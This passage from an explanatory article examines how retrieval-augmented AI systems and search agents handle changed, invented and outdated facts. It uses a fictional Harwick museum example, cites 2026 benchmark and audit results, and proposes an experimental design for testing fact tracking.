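| 80% of questions | 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.92 | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 |
| 50% of questions | 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.84 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.48 |

When the retriever gets this much worse, accuracy falls by about 8 points on unchanged facts and about 25 on changed ones. The drop is larger for changed facts because a − m, which determines how much a retrieval failure lowers accuracy, is 0.85 for them and 0.27 for unchanged facts. If only 5% of a benchmark's questions concern changed facts, the system with the better retriever scores 0.91 overall, and its developers may never learn that it gets a quarter of the questions about changed facts wrong.

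Invented facts test the retriever in the same way, because m is close to zero when nobody has written about the Harwick museum. With an invented fact, unlike a changed one, the model has no old answer to repeat, so the retriever is more likely to have caused a wrong answer.

In practice, m can be high. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports that, without retrieval, a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of 3,869 questions from existing benchmarks exactly right, and Qwen3-32B answered 18.58%. The team chose Qwen3-32B to write the answers in its experiments because its score was lower. This choice reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

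Models can still answer some harder questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions designed to need long searches. With all tools switched off, one model answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. The paper also introduces 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), which also uses fresh facts, reports scores under 11% without web tools and under 50% with them.

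The calculation is too simple because it treats m as fixed. *LiveBrowseComp* also describes a test in which agents could search as usual, but every document that supported the right answer had been removed from the collection. On average, the agents got 6.2% of questions right, compared with 26.1% without search. After a fruitless search, they failed to give some answers that they could have given from memory. That isn't entirely bad, since a visitor may prefer "I couldn't find the closing day" to a guess, but it doesn't help anyone when an agent replaces a correct answer from memory with a wrong one from a page.

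### Does an agent give up its first answer?

An agent might answer "Monday" from memory and then search. To study this, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, recorded wrong answers that models gave without evidence, put each one back into the conversation, and supplied passages containing the right answer. As a control, the same model read the same passages without the earlier answer.

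When the conversation contained a confident earlier answer, the open model Nemotron-3-Nano was right 16.1 percentage points less often. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss-120b. The gpt-oss model declined to answer more often than it repeated the error, and these two failures need different fixes.

Pagadala and colleagues also let two models search for themselves. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of needed documents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0. In a smaller test with about 25 questions per model, the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results, and the models often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly in the prompt helped much more, raising accuracy by 51.0 points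 for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. But Nemotron still used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage.

The remembered answers in this study were never correct, whereas an outdated answer once was and may be stored more firmly. The figures could therefore understate how hard it is to give up the old Harwick closing day. But an agent that notices the date has passed can explain why its answer is outdated, which should make the answer easier to give up.

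### Assistants with live search

Only the company that runs a commercial assistant can swap its index, so outside auditors ask about recent events and check the answers. The largest such audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages.

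Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* reports that a study of more than 3,000 chatbot answers found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. In one example from Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, Copilot gave the wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary elections because it missed the May 2025 vote. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that a Polish repetition of the study produced similar results.

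The 20% figure from the EBU (2025) covers both invented details and outdated information, so it doesn't measure how often answers are out of date. Only outdated information suggests that an answer failed to follow a change. The assistants have also changed since 2025.

A newer test was more encouraging. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published results for 30 questions built on false claims by foreign governments. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the example "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a Russian attack in Kyiv that June. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, the six chatbots mostly corrected such claims and did better than four search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.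 But a loaded question about a bombing gives a chatbot an obvious reason to search, which makes it easier than a request that gives no hint of a recent change.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) measured how much harder it is for models to find a change when the question doesn't ask about it directly. In the paper's opening example, Gemini 3.1 Pro put the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in an itinerary for Normandy, although the museum is closed until October 2027. The same model found the closure when asked whether the museum would be open.

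The benchmark covers people who died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. A direct question is whether the person is alive or still in the post. An indirect question is a request for suggestions, such as veteran French actresses for a jury, and the model fails if it recommends the person who has died. Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended that person in all three of its answers with search switched off. If the model then leaves the person out with search on, that is good evidence that the search caused the change.

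The table gives results with each company's own search tool and the models set to reason at length.

| Model | Death, asked directly | Death, asked indirectly | Left office, asked directly | Left office, asked indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |

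When the models reasoned less, the gap on deaths was larger, with a median of 40.5 points across the models tested with their own search tools. The gap arose mostly because the models hadn't run a search that could have revealed the death. In tests with a shared search tool, runs without such a search accounted for at least 75% of the failures on deaths in 13 of 15 combinations of model and setting. These are not error rates for ordinary use, because the filter keeps only requests where models answering from memory give the outdated answer every time. But they show that a system can miss a fact its answer depends on, even if it tracks that fact when the question names it.

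### A study with all four edits

None of these experiments applies all four edits to the same system. A study that did could start with 300 facts in three groups of 100. The generator would know the facts in one group from training, have an outdated answer for those in another, and have no answer for the third, which would be invented. The retriever, the generator and its weights would stay fixed, and the experimenter would rebuild the index after every edit to the corpus. For each fact, the system would answer in these conditions:

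| Condition | In Harwick | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, run twice | Original question and corpus | "Tuesday" both times |
| Reworded question | "Which day should I avoid?" | "Tuesday" |
| New meaning | "On which day is admission free?" | "Sunday" |
| Changed fact | Wednesday replaces Tuesday everywhere | "Wednesday" |
| Changed style | Every page with the closing day rewritten at equal length | "Tuesday" |
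| Placebo | The ticket price changed everywhere | "Tuesday" |
| No passages | Original question, search switched off | Whatever is in memory |

The second baseline run shows how often answers change by chance. New values should be plausible. In the outdated group, half of the edits should restore the value the model remembers, so that the edited text sometimes matches its memory and sometimes contradicts it. Whenever the system fails, the experimenter should check whether it retrieved the edited passage, then put the passage directly into the prompt and ask again. If the answer is now right, the search caused the failure.

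The main score should be the share of facts for which the system gives the expected answer after all four edits. Separate averages for each edit are not enough, because a system that passes each edit for 90% of the facts could pass all four for anywhere from 60% to 90% of them. With 300 facts, a score of 80% would have a 95% interval of about 75% to 84%.

The experimenter should decide before the first run which results would count against tracking. The clearest would be that changing the fact alters the answer no more often than changing the ticket price does. Another would be that style edits change answers about as often as fact edits do. A third would be that the system follows the edit for 95 of the 100 invented facts but only 40 of the 100 known ones. It would then be using the passages mainly when it had nothing in memory, so its high score on invented facts would be weak evidence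 about how it handles a museum it had learned about in training.

Editing a corpus can't test whether the corpus keeps up with changes in the world. Testing that requires real changes with known dates, such as new opening hours or the handover after an election. The system would answer the same questions every day from a week before each change to a month after it, along with indirect requests like "Plan a Wednesday in Harwick for me". Daily copies of the corpus would show when the new page arrived. If the system still gives the old answer after that, the retriever or the generator has failed, and if the page never arrives, whoever maintains the corpus is at fault.
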